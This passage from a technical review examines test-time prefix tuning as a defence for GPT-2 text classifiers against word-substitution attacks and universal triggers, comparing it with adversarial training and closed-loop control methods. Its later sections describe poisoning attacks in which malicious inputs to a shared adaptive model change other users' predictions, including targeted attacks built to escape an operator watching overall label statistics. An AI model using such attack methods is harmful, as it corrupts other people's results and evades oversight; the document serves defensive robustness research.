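The defended classifier could average 50% by guessing, or by classifying half of the altered reviews correctly and consistently misclassifying the other half because of the attack. These results don't distinguish the two cases. Doing so would require the classifier's answers on individual reviews, or at least its confidence in them.

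#### AG's News

AG's News provides better evidence on in-sentence attacks. The undefended classifier scores about 43% under PWWS, SCPN and TextBugger, so replacing it with random guessing, which would score 25%, would lower accuracy. Adding the prefix raises accuracy by 11, 5 and 9 points respectively. These gains are modest, and the largest, under PWWS, amounts to a net correction of about one error in five.

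Even these gains may not come from the matching loss. PWWS and TextBugger stop altering a text once the classifier's label changes, so the altered text often lies just past the boundary between two labels. Almost any small change to the classifier would restore the original label for some of these texts. Comparing the tuned prefix with a random one of similar size would help to separate the two explanations. This objection is weaker for triggers, because the search for a trigger doesn't stop at the boundary and triggers often work on other models too. A slight change to the prefix therefore probably wouldn't disable them.

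VIPER on AG's News is the one clear failure, with accuracy at chance both before and after tuning. One possible reason is that GPT-2 splits a word with unfamiliar characters into several rare tokens, so the word's meaning may never reach the activations. A prefix can't restore information that isn't there. The test by Eger and colleagues showed that people don't have this problem.

Some attacks also destroy information for human readers, which would limit how well any defence could work. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, measured this for TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones. They gave graduate students in machine learning 250 passages with yes-or-no questions. About a third of the passages were originals, and the rest were altered versions that had fooled a classifier. The students answered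 85% correctly on the originals and 74% on the altered versions, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. They suspected tampering in 29% of the altered passages and 6% of the originals. If PWWS, which also replaces words, does similar damage, the altered text still contains plenty of information that a better defence could use.

### Comparison with defences that act during training

The main alternative Yang and Liu tested is adversarial training of the base prefix. They also tried variants with an extra term that penalises differences between predictions on original inputs and on inputs with shifted word vectors, but these variants had poor accuracy. They suggest that a prefix has too few parameters for these variants to be easy to optimise.

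The two approaches can be combined, since the added prefix works on top of any base prefix. The next table shows results with an adversarially trained base prefix. It leaves out SST-2 because, for that dataset, the rows with and without the defence in the paper's main table seem to come from different variants of adversarial training.

| Attack | AG's News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.46 → 90.26 | 77.22 → 77.65 |
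| PWWS | 50.91 → 56.45 | 27.43 → 33.88 |
| VIPER | 26.30 → 31.25 | 28.58 → 33.98 |
| SCPN | 45.25 → 48.03 | 46.83 → 46.92 |
| TextBugger | 47.11 → 54.66 | 34.94 → 38.21 |
| Universal trigger | 59.74 → 87.26 | 35.76 → 76.15 |

Adversarial training raised clean accuracy by three to five points, which is unusual because it often lowers clean accuracy. Yang and Liu attribute the gain to regularisation, as the shifted examples stop the prefix from overfitting the training set. The gain suggests that the ordinary base prefix was not a very strong classifier.

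They write that an ordinary base prefix with their defence is more robust than an adversarially trained one without it. This is true in eight of the ten comparisons on these two datasets, but the defence has lower accuracy against VIPER on AG's News (24.93% against 26.30%) and SCPN on SNLI (43.37% against 46.83%). The differences are mostly small, except for triggers. Combining the defence with adversarial training usually gives the best result, and the improvement is largest for triggers on AG's News, where accuracy reaches 87.26%.

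Yang and Liu also fine-tuned all of GPT-2 medium with adversarial training. On SST-2, this model scored 48.38% under PWWS and 14.17% against triggers, while the ordinary prefix with the defence scored 50.36% and 85.72%. The PWWS scores are close, but the fine-tuned model faced a harder test if the attacker searched directly against it and only transferred the attack to the defended prefix. The same difference in access may explain part of the gap on triggers, but that gap is too large for it to explain entirely.

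#### Data augmentation

Yang and Liu's last comparison is with data augmentation, which is so slow that they used it only for SST-2 in their main experiment, with PWWS as the attack. They recorded the results after 20, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the training set). When they added their defence, they computed the reference subspace from all the training examples that the model classified correctly, including the altered ones.

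| Epochs | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.15 → 86.93 | 48.11 → 55.57 | 42.12 → 51.62 | 48.11 → 57.33 | 47.01 → 52.00 | 10.43 → 70.07 |
| 50 | 86.82 → 86.66 | 55.08 → 58.26 | 35.04 → 48.05 | 44.65 → 58.98 | 49.37 → 51.73 | 3.13 → 83.47 |
| 100 | 91.21 → 90.39 | 56.62 → 62.55 | 23.01 → 46.95 | 38.55 → 59.25 | 45.14 → 54.75 | 7.91 → 86.38 |

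Augmentation works against PWWS, the attack it uses. After 100 epochs, it reaches 56.62% accuracy under that attack without any tuning at inference, six percentage points more than the added prefix achieves with an ordinary base prefix. After 20 and 50 epochs, it is also slightly ahead under TextBugger, another attack that replaces words.

The augmented classifier overfits to one kind of attack. As training goes on, its accuracy under PWWS rises, but its accuracy falls from 42.12% to 23.01% under VIPER and from 48.11% to 38.55% under SCPN. Triggers defeat it throughout. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), which proposes another way to correct a model at inference, also describes adversarial training in general as less effective against perturbations that the developer did not foresee.

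The added prefix doesn't depend on a particular attack, and it repairs most of this damage. It improves all fifteen scores under attack but lowers the clean scores by 0.22, 0.16 and 0.82 points. These losses are small, but the last is larger than any gain in clean accuracy in the earlier tables. The combination after 100 epochs has the highest PWWS score on SST-2 among these classifiers, 62.55%, which is well above chance.

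### What happens to attention

Yang and Liu also examined the attention weights in the top layer to see how the added prefix changes the way the model processes an altered text.

For in-sentence attacks, Yang and Liu mainly observe that the added prefix flattens the attention weights. Their slides show one TextBugger example under three conditions. With the base prefix, the model labels the original text positive and the altered text negative. With the added prefix, it labels the altered text positive and spreads attention more evenly over the tokens. They describe this as averaging the attention.

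Flattening could help by reducing the influence of an altered word that had attracted too much weight, but it also reduces the influence of the words that carry the sentiment. A model that weighs "filler" no more heavily than "it" has less to base its answer on. This may help explain the middling scores under in-sentence attacks, although the maps alone aren't enough to establish this.

Triggers have a different effect. Here Yang and Liu estimate how important each token is to the prediction. Over the whole test set, the added prefix reduces their measure of how much the trigger distracts the model from 67.67% to 61.68%, and raises their measure of how well the model picks out the key tokens of the original text from 48.05% to 71.63%. Most of the change therefore seems to be in how well the model finds the key tokens, with the trigger almost as distracting as before, although Yang and Liu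 summarise the result in their slides as ignoring the distraction.

Yang and Liu acknowledge that attention is disputed as an explanation of a model's behaviour, and there are good reasons for caution. A position can have a large weight but contribute little if its value vector is short. By the top layer, the activation at each word also contains information from many earlier words, so attention to the position of "filler" isn't the same as attention to the word "filler". The tuning acts on the lowest three layers, while the maps come from the last of 24, so the changes in the maps could result from the model having already recovered the right answer in a lower layer, rather than show how it recovers the answer.

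### Other defences for text classifiers

No independent group seems to have published a replication of these results, and later work on robust text classification often doesn't include a comparison with this defence. Two of the closest later papers don't cite it. Their experiments are still useful because they show what similar methods achieve under a more direct attack.

*PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) also puts trainable vectors in front of every layer of a frozen model, in this case BERT already fine-tuned for the task. It trains the vectors in advance with adversarial training and leaves them fixed at inference. To protect clean accuracy, it discards a shifted training example $X'$ if learning from it would be likely to raise the loss on the original example $X$. It estimates this by checking whether the loss gradients for the two examples point in broadly opposite directions,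 because a step that lowers the loss on $X'$ will then raise it on $X$. Without this filter, clean accuracy on SST-2 drops from 92.6% to 91.5%, while accuracy under TextFooler rises slightly, from 20.8% to 21.5%.

The researchers ran the attacks against the model with the vectors in place and counted how many queries each attack needed. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 4.9% to 20.8% under TextFooler, from 2.9% to 15.6% under BERT-Attack, and from 26.3% to 41.8% under TextBugger. These scores are all below chance, but they may be better evidence of robustness than a score of 50.36% in a transfer attack, because the attacker could keep trying new versions of each review against the defended model and TextFooler still failed on a fifth of them. The vectors also help to some extent on similar data. Vectors trained on SST-2 raised the TextFooler score of a BERT model for long film reviews from 12.2%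 to 34.0%, almost as much as vectors trained on the long reviews.

Fine-tuning a model like BERT usually involves adding a new output layer with random initial weights. Raman and colleagues instead added a phrase such as "the answer is" to the input, had the model fill in a word, and fine-tuned all of its weights in that format. With RoBERTa on SST-2, this raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 40.2% to 46.9% without adversarial training, and to 53.8% with it. The advantage disappeared when they started from a model with no pretraining, so they conclude that it comes partly from keeping the task close to pretraining. The randomly initialised output layer also did harm by itself.

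Yang and Liu's classifier already has this format, since it answers a question by predicting the next token. Its low scores without the added prefix show that the format isn't enough to make a prefix-tuned model robust. Raman and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on AG's News. With the prompt format, its accuracy was 93.8% on clean text and 61.0% under TextBugger, or 64.4% under TextBugger with adversarial training. Yang and Liu's defended classifier scored 86.50% on clean text and 51.79% under TextBugger. This suggests that full fine-tuning may be the better starting point if storage isn't a concern, but the attacks differed. Raman and colleagues restricted TextBugger to substituting words, at most 30% of them on AG's News.

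Differences like these make it risky to compare robust accuracy between papers. Under an attack called TextBugger, undefended classifiers on SST-2 score 8.84% in Yang and Liu's experiments, 26.3% in those of Zheng and colleagues and 65.4% in those of Raman and colleagues. The experiments differ in both the models used and the changes the attack may make. For this dataset, Raman and colleagues capped changes at 10% of the words. The spread between the three baselines is larger than the effect of any of the three defences under this attack.

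Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, also adjust the model at prediction time. They train several adapters, small modules added to a pretrained model, on clean text and on the output of known attacks, then mix them in different proportions for prediction. They tested this on five tasks with six attacks and report the best balance of robustness and training efficiency among the methods they compared, including against attacks they had not trained on. Their method needs examples of some attacks in advance, whereas the added prefix needs only correctly classified training data.

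## When one prediction depends on the rest of the batch

An ordinary classifier labels each review separately, so it doesn't matter which other reviews arrive at the same time. Test-time prefix tuning changes this. All the inputs in a batch $S_T$ contribute to one matching loss and share the added prefix that comes out of it, so the label of a review $x$ depends on the whole batch:

$$\hat{y}(x, S_T) = \arg\max_y P\left(y \mid x;\; P_\theta + P'_{\psi(S_T)}\right).$$

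The same review can get a different label depending on which other reviews are in its batch. In their main experiments, Yang and Liu fill each batch with as many tokens as a fixed share of the graphics card's memory allows. A card with more memory would therefore produce different batches and could in principle change some of the labels.

Some inputs have more influence on the prefix than others. If the norm in the matching loss is the square root of the sum of squared entries, the derivative of one layer's term with respect to the activation of input $t$ is

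$$\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{s \in S_T} \lVert r_s \rVert^2}},$$

where $r_t$ is the residual of that input. An input with a residual of length 10 pulls ten times as hard as one with a residual of length 1. If a batch contains one such input and three ordinary ones, tuning mostly works on the unusual one, and the other three have to use a prefix designed for it.

### Subtracting the mean

For batches of more than one input, Yang and Liu subtract the batch's mean activation from every row before they measure the distance to the reference subspace. With a single input, the mean is the input's own activation $h$, so subtracting it would give $h - h = 0$. The loss and its gradient would then be zero whatever the prefix does, and the prefix would not be tuned. They therefore skip the subtraction at batch size 1.

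With two inputs, the centred rows are $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ and $(h_2 - h_1)/2$, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two activations. Both could be far from the clean region without raising the loss. If an attack moves every activation in a larger batch by the same vector, the mean also moves by that vector, so subtracting the mean removes the shift and the loss doesn't change.

Centring improves accuracy against universal triggers, even though this flaw looks serious for them because they put the same words in front of many inputs. The table gives the percentage accuracy on SST-2 under the trigger attack with the ordinary base prefix. Without the defence, accuracy is 5.05%.

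| Batch size | No centring | Batch mean | Mean stored from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.09 | not possible | 87.92 |
| 2 | 78.20 | 84.73 | 87.70 |
| 4 | 80.23 | 86.66 | 87.64 |

For the variant in the last column, Yang and Liu compute the mean activation of the correctly classified training examples once, in advance, and subtract that. This works at any batch size, and at size 1 it is almost 15 points better than no centring.

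A possible reason is that the projection $Q$ leaves out the mean $m$ of the training activations. Principal component analysis subtracts $m$ before finding the main directions of these activations, so a full description of the clean region would be the reference subspace shifted by $m$. Without that shift, $Q$ describes a subspace through the origin, while the clean activations surround $m$, which is generally somewhere else.

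Write a test activation as $h = m + c + s$, where $c$ is the normal difference between this review and the average one, and $s$ is the shift due to the attack. With bars for averages over the batch, the three versions measure the following residuals:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no centring:} \quad & (m + c + s)(I - Q) \\
\text{batch mean:} \quad & (c - \bar{c} + s - \bar{s})(I - Q) \\
\text{stored mean:} \quad & (c + s)(I - Q).
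\end{aligned}$$

Suppose $m$ lies 3 units from the subspace, $c$ lies within it, and a trigger pushes every activation 1 unit further out. Without centring, the residual has length 4, of which the attack caused only 1. Removing all of it would move the activation 3 units past the clean region. With the batch mean, the residual is zero, so the attack goes undetected. With the stored mean, the residual has length 1, which is the part that needs correcting.

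Real triggers don't move every activation equally, so subtracting the batch mean leaves part of the shift in place. Yang and Liu also search for a separate trigger for each class, so a batch with both positive and negative reviews can contain two. An incomplete signal about the attack may still be more useful than one mixed with a large constant unrelated to the attack. This would explain the order of the three columns, although Yang and Liu did not test the explanation directly.

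Without centring, accuracy also rises with batch size, from 73.09% to 80.23%, probably because tuning on several reviews with the same trigger averages out what is specific to each review. With the stored mean, the differences between the three batch sizes are within sampling error.

Under VIPER, the stored mean lowers accuracy at batch size 1 from 43.99% to 40.25%. Yang and Liu tried this variant only on SST-2 and only with the ordinary base prefix.

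On AG's News, the effect of batch size depends on the attack. Going from the large batches of the main experiments to single inputs, without centring, lowers accuracy under PWWS from 53.91% to 46.47% but raises it under VIPER from 24.93% to 35.82%. The 24.93% is at chance, and one explanation was that VIPER's unfamiliar characters leave the model too little information to recover. The rise to 35.82% counts against that explanation for at least some of the texts. Tuning one prefix for a whole batch may have contributed to the low accuracy.

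### Settings chosen for a known attack

In the main experiments, either all the inputs in a batch have been altered by the same attack or none have. A deployed system would receive altered and unaltered texts together. Yang and Liu simulate this by combining two versions of the test set, such as the clean reviews and the reviews altered by TextBugger. In this test they use an adversarially trained base prefix, a batch size of 1 and no centring.

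At batch size 1, no input can affect another, so mixing the data does not by itself change any prediction. However, all inputs now have to share one learning rate and one number of steps. In the other experiments, Yang and Liu chose these settings on development data altered by the attack being tested. Here they chose them once, on development data with triggers, and kept them fixed. The table shows the percentage accuracy on SST-2.

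| Test data | Without the defence | One setting for all | Settings tuned for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and TextBugger | 60.65 | 69.71 | 74.66 |
| VIPER and TextBugger | 17.76 | 46.02 | 50.66 |
| SCPN and TextBugger | 29.57 | 55.63 | 57.75 |
| Trigger and TextBugger | 18.12 | 70.04 | 71.28 |

The difference between the last two columns is how much knowing the attack in advance improves the defence. Without that knowledge, the defence still helps, but its gain on clean and TextBugger data is about a third smaller.

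Most of that loss seems to come from the clean reviews. Each figure is the average of two equal halves. The first and last rows share the TextBugger half and differ by 0.33 points in the third column, so accuracy on clean reviews must be about 0.7 points lower than accuracy under triggers. With settings tuned for triggers, accuracy under triggers at batch size 1 was 87.37%, so accuracy on clean reviews would be about 87%, compared with about 94% without the defence.

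This qualifies the earlier finding that the defence leaves clean accuracy intact, which holds when the developer chooses the settings with clean data in mind. In deployment, inputs aren't labelled as clean or adversarial, and a step size large enough to undo a trigger apparently causes some errors on reviews that needed no correction. On AG's News, the same calculation gives a clean accuracy of 87% to 90%, so the loss there is small or absent.

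The gains on mixed AG's News data are harder to judge. Yang and Liu report that the undefended classifier scores 52.38% on clean and TextBugger texts together. But in their main results, what appears to be the same classifier scores 89.46% on clean texts and 47.11% on TextBugger texts, which average 68.29%. The defended classifier scores 71.36% on the mixed data, about 19 points above the first baseline and 3 above the second.

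None of these tests mixes clean and altered inputs in the same batch. Yang and Liu use single inputs to avoid mixing them, and recommend batches of two or four only for conventional tests in which all the data have gone through the same attack.

### When adaptation carries over

A batch can also influence later ones if the system keeps what it has tuned. Yang and Liu discard the added prefix after each batch, but some test-time adaptation methods continue from the last update. In *TAPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches for a defence that tunes learned prompts in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They varied how many images the system processes before it resets the prompt. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. *TAPT* doesn't name the attack used in this comparison, but a neighbouring experiment uses PGD-100, which takes 100 gradient steps to find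 a small change to the pixels.

| Reset after | ImageNet | Average of ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 49.92 | 47.85 |
| 8 images | 51.14 | 47.53 |
| 32 images | 51.62 | 44.50 |
| Never | 0.48 | 3.79 |

Carrying the prompt over for a short time helps slightly on ImageNet, the dataset that supplied the defence's stored statistics, and hurts on the other datasets. If the prompt is never reset, the classifier becomes nearly useless. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 0.48%, only a little better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

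Wang and colleagues recommend resetting the prompt after every image, because an attacker could poison a prompt that carries over from one image to the next. They describe this as giving up marginal gains for safety. A stronger reason to reset is that, in their own results, the prompt collapsed without anyone trying to poison it.

*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) suggests how such a collapse can happen. It studies other adaptation methods, which train a model on its own predictions as if they were correct labels. The paper shows that if images the model has already misclassified keep coming back, each update makes it more confident in the mistake and shifts the boundary between classes, until it stops predicting some classes. The person submitting the images doesn't need to alter them or have access to the model's weights, and an ordinary user could cause the same problem by accident. In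 a simplified simulation, the model collapsed completely only when the method also trained on randomly varied copies of the images, and slower updates reduced the damage. Hoang and colleagues see no remedy for a collapsed model except restoring its original parameters.

### Inputs that harm other people's predictions

In the attacks discussed so far, someone alters an input so that the model gets that input wrong. Adaptation makes another kind possible, in which an attacker submits inputs to a shared service to change the answers that other users receive. This is a form of poisoning, a term that usually refers to tampering with training data, but here the tampering happens while the model is in use. *FedPoisonTTP*, a 2025 paper that extends the threat to models personalised across many devices, summarises earlier experiments in which a few malicious inputs substantially degraded adaptation.

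Most of this research concerns image classifiers with batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance over the batch. Many adaptation methods compute these statistics from the test batch, so every image affects how the model processes the others. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this in batches of 200 images. In the targeted test, the attacker tries to make the model give one particular image from another user a label the attacker has chosen. With 40 malicious images in the batch, this worked 83.91% of the time on CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. With 20 malicious images, it worked 97.78% of the time on a similarly damaged version of ImageNet.

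#### Medians and filters

Park and colleagues propose replacing the batch mean with the median. If one of $n$ values changes by $L$, the mean changes by $L/n$, so a single extreme input can move it any distance. If the attacker controls less than half of the batch, the median stays between the smallest and largest values from the other inputs. In the two tests above, using the median reduced the attack's success rate to 19.16% and 0.36%. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 14.92% to 15.19% on CIFAR10-C and from 66.62% to 69.55% on ImageNet.

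The protection is incomplete. An attacker can still move the median within the range of the honest values. The method also still estimates the variance by averaging squared deviations, because using a median there as well lowered accuracy too much.

Another common countermeasure is to filter out inputs the model is uncertain about before computing an update. Park and colleagues found that malicious inputs tend to produce confident predictions, so they pass the filter. Malicious inputs made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards.

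#### Attackers with less information

Park and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method and everyone else's inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that this overstates the risk. Their attacker knows the original weights but can't see other users' inputs or the weights as they change. Even so, the strongest attack they tested raised the error rate of a simple adaptation method on CIFAR10-C from 19.72% to 73.86%. The error rates of two more advanced methods stayed below 20% when the malicious inputs arrived evenly over time.

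Su and colleagues then added countermeasures to the simple method one at a time. Filtering out uncertain inputs lowered the error rate from 73.86% to 35.86% under an attack that relies on uncertain predictions, but only from 54.07% to 46.24% under one that produces confident ones. Also requiring consistent predictions across varied copies of each image lowered the two rates to 20.05% and 24.01%. Updating a slow-moving average of the weights lowered both error rates a little further, almost to the level without an attack.

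A more recent attack weakens that reassurance. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) consider an attacker who wants the model to misclassify only images that carry a particular mark, so an operator monitoring the overall mix of predicted labels would notice little. The attacker again knows the original weights but doesn't see anyone else's inputs. On CIFAR10-C, the attack succeeded on about 91% of images with one type of mark, averaged over five adaptation methods.

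Filtering didn't help, for the reason Park and colleagues had found. Median normalisation still let the attack succeed about 80% of the time. Averaging the weights over time lowered the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen made that change without optimising the attack against the averaging, so an optimised attack may succeed more often.

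Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, try to make individual predictions more reliable before the model learns from them. Their method makes several blurred or otherwise varied copies of each image, compares the resulting activations, and drops the version that agrees least with the rest. It then averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to those that agree. They report better robustness and competitive clean accuracy on three image datasets. In their experiments, the attacker prepares the inputs in advance on a substitute model, so the results don't show how the method would perform against inputs designed to survive the blurring.

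### Risks for a prefix that lasts one batch

Discarding the added prefix after each batch prevents the slow collapse in the TAPT experiment and any poisoning that has to build up over time. Every batch starts from the same base prefix, so a malicious input can't affect a later batch. This protection depends on a complete reset. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients, so an implementation that restored the prefix but kept those averages would still pass some information to later batches.

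Discarding the prefix doesn't protect the other inputs in the same batch. Park and colleagues measured attack success rates of 83.91% and 97.78% against a method that only recomputes its normalisation statistics for each batch, and all the earlier batches in that test were harmless. An attack can therefore succeed within one batch, without any damage accumulated from earlier batches.

Those figures don't transfer directly to Yang and Liu's classifier. GPT-2 normalises the activation at each position separately, so an ordinary prediction doesn't depend on batch statistics. The inputs affect each other only through the shared prefix and, with batch centring, through the mean in the loss. But the trigger results show that the prefix can change labels, so an attacker who could steer it might change other users' labels too. They could try submitting an input with a very large residual, which would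 dominate the gradient. There seems to be no published test of such an attack on prefix tuning.

The countermeasures from image classification fit this case poorly. Averaging over time is impossible if the system keeps no state. A median could replace the batch mean in the loss, but the inputs would still share a prefix. Filtering out unusual inputs would exclude the ones the defence is supposed to repair.

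If the system processes each input separately, an attacker's input can't affect anyone else's prediction, though the attacker can still design an input to defeat the tuning on that same input. On SST-2, the stored mean restores the accuracy against triggers that tuning on single inputs would otherwise lose, and an attacker can't change that mean by submitting inputs. Processing inputs separately does require running the tuning once per input instead of once per batch.

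## Correcting activations directly: closed-loop control

A prefix changes activations only indirectly. A more direct defence adds a separate correction to the activations for each input. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) proposed this for image classifiers, and Yang and Liu use its theory to explain their method.

The theory treats a network as a process that unfolds in time, with the layers as time steps. The activation $x_t$ at layer $t$ is the state of the process, and the layer's computation $F_t$ produces the next state. The defence adds a correction $u_t$, which control theorists call the control:

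$$x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t).$$

A closed-loop controller measures the state of a system and responds to it, like a thermostat, while an open-loop controller follows a plan made in advance, like a heater on a timer. Chen and colleagues count ordinary and adversarial training as open-loop control, because both set the weights once and the network then uses them for every input. Their own method is closed-loop, because its corrections depend on the activations that each input produces.

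### Choosing the corrections

A thermostat has a target temperature, but nobody knows the right activations for a new image. The defence therefore aims for the region where the activations of clean data lie. In a follow-up paper, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, look for the corrections that minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert f_t(x_t + u_t) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{c}{2} \lVert u_t \rVert^2 \right).$$

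Here $f_t$ measures the distance from the clean region at layer $t$, and the constant $c$ sets the penalty for large corrections. This sum is the running cost, since every layer adds to it. Control problems often also have a terminal cost for missing the final target. In a classifier the final target is the correct label, which is unknown at inference, so the terminal cost is zero.

The clean region can be a linear subspace found by principal component analysis, as in the prefix defence. It can also be learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction tends to be less accurate for activations unlike the training data, so its error serves as the distance from the clean region.

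With a linear subspace and a single layer, the best correction has a simple formula. If $Q$ is the projection onto the subspace, the corrected activation is

$$x + u = xQ + \rho\, x(I - Q), \qquad \rho = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The correction keeps the part of the activation inside the subspace and shrinks the residual by the factor $\rho$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation $(1, 2)$ had residual $(-0.6, 0.8)$. With $c = 0$, direct correction moves the activation to $(1.6, 1.2)$, the nearest point on the line. With $c = 1$, it moves the activation halfway there, to $(1.3, 1.6)$. The prefix in that example could change only the second coordinate, and it moved the activation to $(1, 0.75)$.

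### Solving for all layers together

Treating each layer separately ignores the effect of a correction on later layers. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, takes that effect into account with a second vector at each layer, the adjoint $p_t$. It points in the direction in which a change of activation would lower the cost of the remaining layers fastest. There is no cost after the last layer, so $p_T = 0$, and the other adjoints follow by working backwards. The best correction at layer $t$ maximises the Hamiltonian

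$$H_t = p_{t+1} \cdot F_t(x_t + u_t) - L_t(x_t, u_t),$$

where $L_t$ is the layer's own running cost. Maximising $H_t$ balances the cost at this layer against the costs further up. Chen and colleagues search for the corrections by successive approximations:

1. Start with the layer-by-layer corrections for $c = 0$.
2. Run the input through the network with the current corrections and store the activations.
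3. Work back from the top layer to the bottom. At each layer, take ten gradient steps that raise $H_t$, then compute the adjoint for the layer below.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 three times in total.

The principle is a necessary condition for the best corrections but not a sufficient one, so the search can satisfy it and still end at a worse solution. The search produces a list of corrections for one input, not a rule for correcting any activation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this list is, strictly speaking, an open-loop solution, and that the search has to start again for every new input.

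### The error bound

Chen, Li and Zhang also derive a limit on how far the corrected activations can be from those of the unaltered input. Suppose an attack adds $z$ to a clean input. Split $z$ into a part $z^{\parallel}$ inside the clean subspace and a part $z^{\perp}$ at right angles to it. If every layer is linear and orthogonal, meaning that it can rotate or reflect activations but not stretch them, the squared distance after $t$ layers is

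$$\lVert \bar{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2 = \rho^{2t} \lVert z^{\perp} \rVert^2 + \lVert z^{\parallel} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\bar{x}_t$ comes from the altered input with corrections and $x_t$ from the clean input without them. For example, let $z^{\perp}$ have length 3 and $z^{\parallel}$ length 1, and let $c = 1$, so that $\rho$ is one half. The squared distance starts at 10 and is about 1.56 after two layers, but it never falls below 1. The formula holds for any $z$, including one designed against the defence. If an attacker keeps the whole change inside the subspace, the corrections do not reduce it.

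The proof also assumes that clean activations lie exactly in the clean region. In practice they usually lie slightly outside it, so the controller changes them too, and the bound doesn't account for the resulting errors on clean inputs.

For linear layers that stretch activations, the equality becomes an upper bound with extra terms, which can be large. For nonlinear networks, the bound has a further term proportional to the square of the attack's size. This version assumes that the attack is small enough and that the layers and distance functions have bounded second derivatives. The 2021 experiments used ReLU, which doesn't meet this last condition because it has a kink at zero. Even where the bound on distance holds, inputs can still be mislabelled, because a small remaining error can cross the boundary between two classes.

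The 2022 paper also analyses the margin, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that flips its label. For a linear classifier with a randomly oriented boundary, projecting inputs onto a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions at least doubles the margin on average. A trained classifier's boundary isn't random, so this result illustrates how projection can help but can't be used to predict how much it will.

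### Results on images

The 2021 experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A gradient-based attack that changed pixels by up to 2/255 of their range reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, and the corrections restored it to 50%. Accuracy fell to 5.6% when *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) attacked the defended network directly.

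The follow-up used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, when the attacker knows the network but not the controller.

| Training | Correction | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 94.71 | 0 |
| Standard | Linear subspaces | 87.04 | 59.98 |
| Standard | Autoencoders | 92.81 | 63.89 |
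| Adversarial | None | 82.39 | 48.72 |
| Adversarial | Linear subspaces | 81.00 | 53.06 |
| Adversarial | Autoencoders | 87.51 | 66.61 |

The autoencoders raise the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network by five points, so they must do more than undo attacks. Their training objective includes the network's classification error on labelled images, so they probably improve classification themselves. The linear subspaces are fitted without this error. They lower the standard network's clean accuracy by almost eight points, which suggests that a linear subspace fits its activations poorly.

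Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the controller. They used three adversarially trained networks and trained new autoencoders on attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the controller raised accuracy from 48.72% to 48.77%, from 49.31% to 49.96%, and from 48.68% to 48.98%. The paper reports an average gain of 0.5 to 1 point, but these numbers average 0.33. The gains are far smaller than the 18 points on ResNet-18 in the main experiment, where the attacker didn't know about the defence, although the autoencoders here were simpler, so the two tests aren't exactly comparable.

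### Prefix tuning as a control problem

In an appendix, Yang and Liu describe their defence in the same terms.

| Control theory | Direct correction | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Activation at each layer | Activation at the output position, at each layer |
| Control | Vector added to the activation | Added prefix at each layer |
| Running cost | Distance from the clean region, plus a penalty on the correction | Matching loss |
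| Terminal cost | None, as the label is unknown | None, as the label is unknown |

Training the base prefix can also be described as a control problem. The label is known during training, so the usual training loss is a terminal cost. Yang and Liu also cite an earlier proof that gradient descent with backpropagation is a form of successive approximations. Ordinary prefix tuning therefore already counts as solving a control problem, and describing it this way doesn't change the algorithm.

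The parallel is inexact. In Yang and Liu's formula, the added prefix is a function of the activation, as closed-loop control requires, but in practice they tune one table of numbers for a whole batch. At batch size 1, this is much like the direct method's search for corrections to a single input, but in larger batches the prefix can't respond to each input separately.

A prefix is also less flexible than a direct correction, which can be any vector, because a prefix acts only through attention. The matching loss doesn't penalize the size of the prefix, so only the step size and the small number of steps keep the change moderate.

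The most important difference is that the direct method's error bound doesn't apply to Yang and Liu's version, and they don't derive another. In the direct method, an attack changes the starting state $x_0$, and the layers then process it as they would any other input. In Yang and Liu's version, the state at the output position starts as the marker, which is the same for every review. The altered words enter later, through attention, and the formula includes their effect in the layer function. The attack therefore changes the process itself, whereas the bound compares two runs of the same process from different starting points. Taking the activations at all positions as the state would fix this, but the matching loss measures only one of those positions.

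One of their experiments also goes against the simple theory that each additional controlled layer shrinks the error further. Applying a matching loss to the lowest three layers makes the model better at picking out the key tokens of a review that follows a trigger, but applying it to all 24 layers lowers the rate at which the model picks them out from 48.05% without any defence to 34.60%.

### PID control of language models

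*PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a later paper from the group behind the direct method, adapts that method to text. A PID controller responds to an error's current size (proportional), its accumulated past (integral) and its rate of change (derivative). In a network, the past consists of the lower layers, so the method fits three linear subspaces at each layer: one to the activations, one to their running sum over the layers so far, and one to the difference between neighbouring layers. It uses the activations at all positions of the text, while Yang and Liu use only those at the output position.

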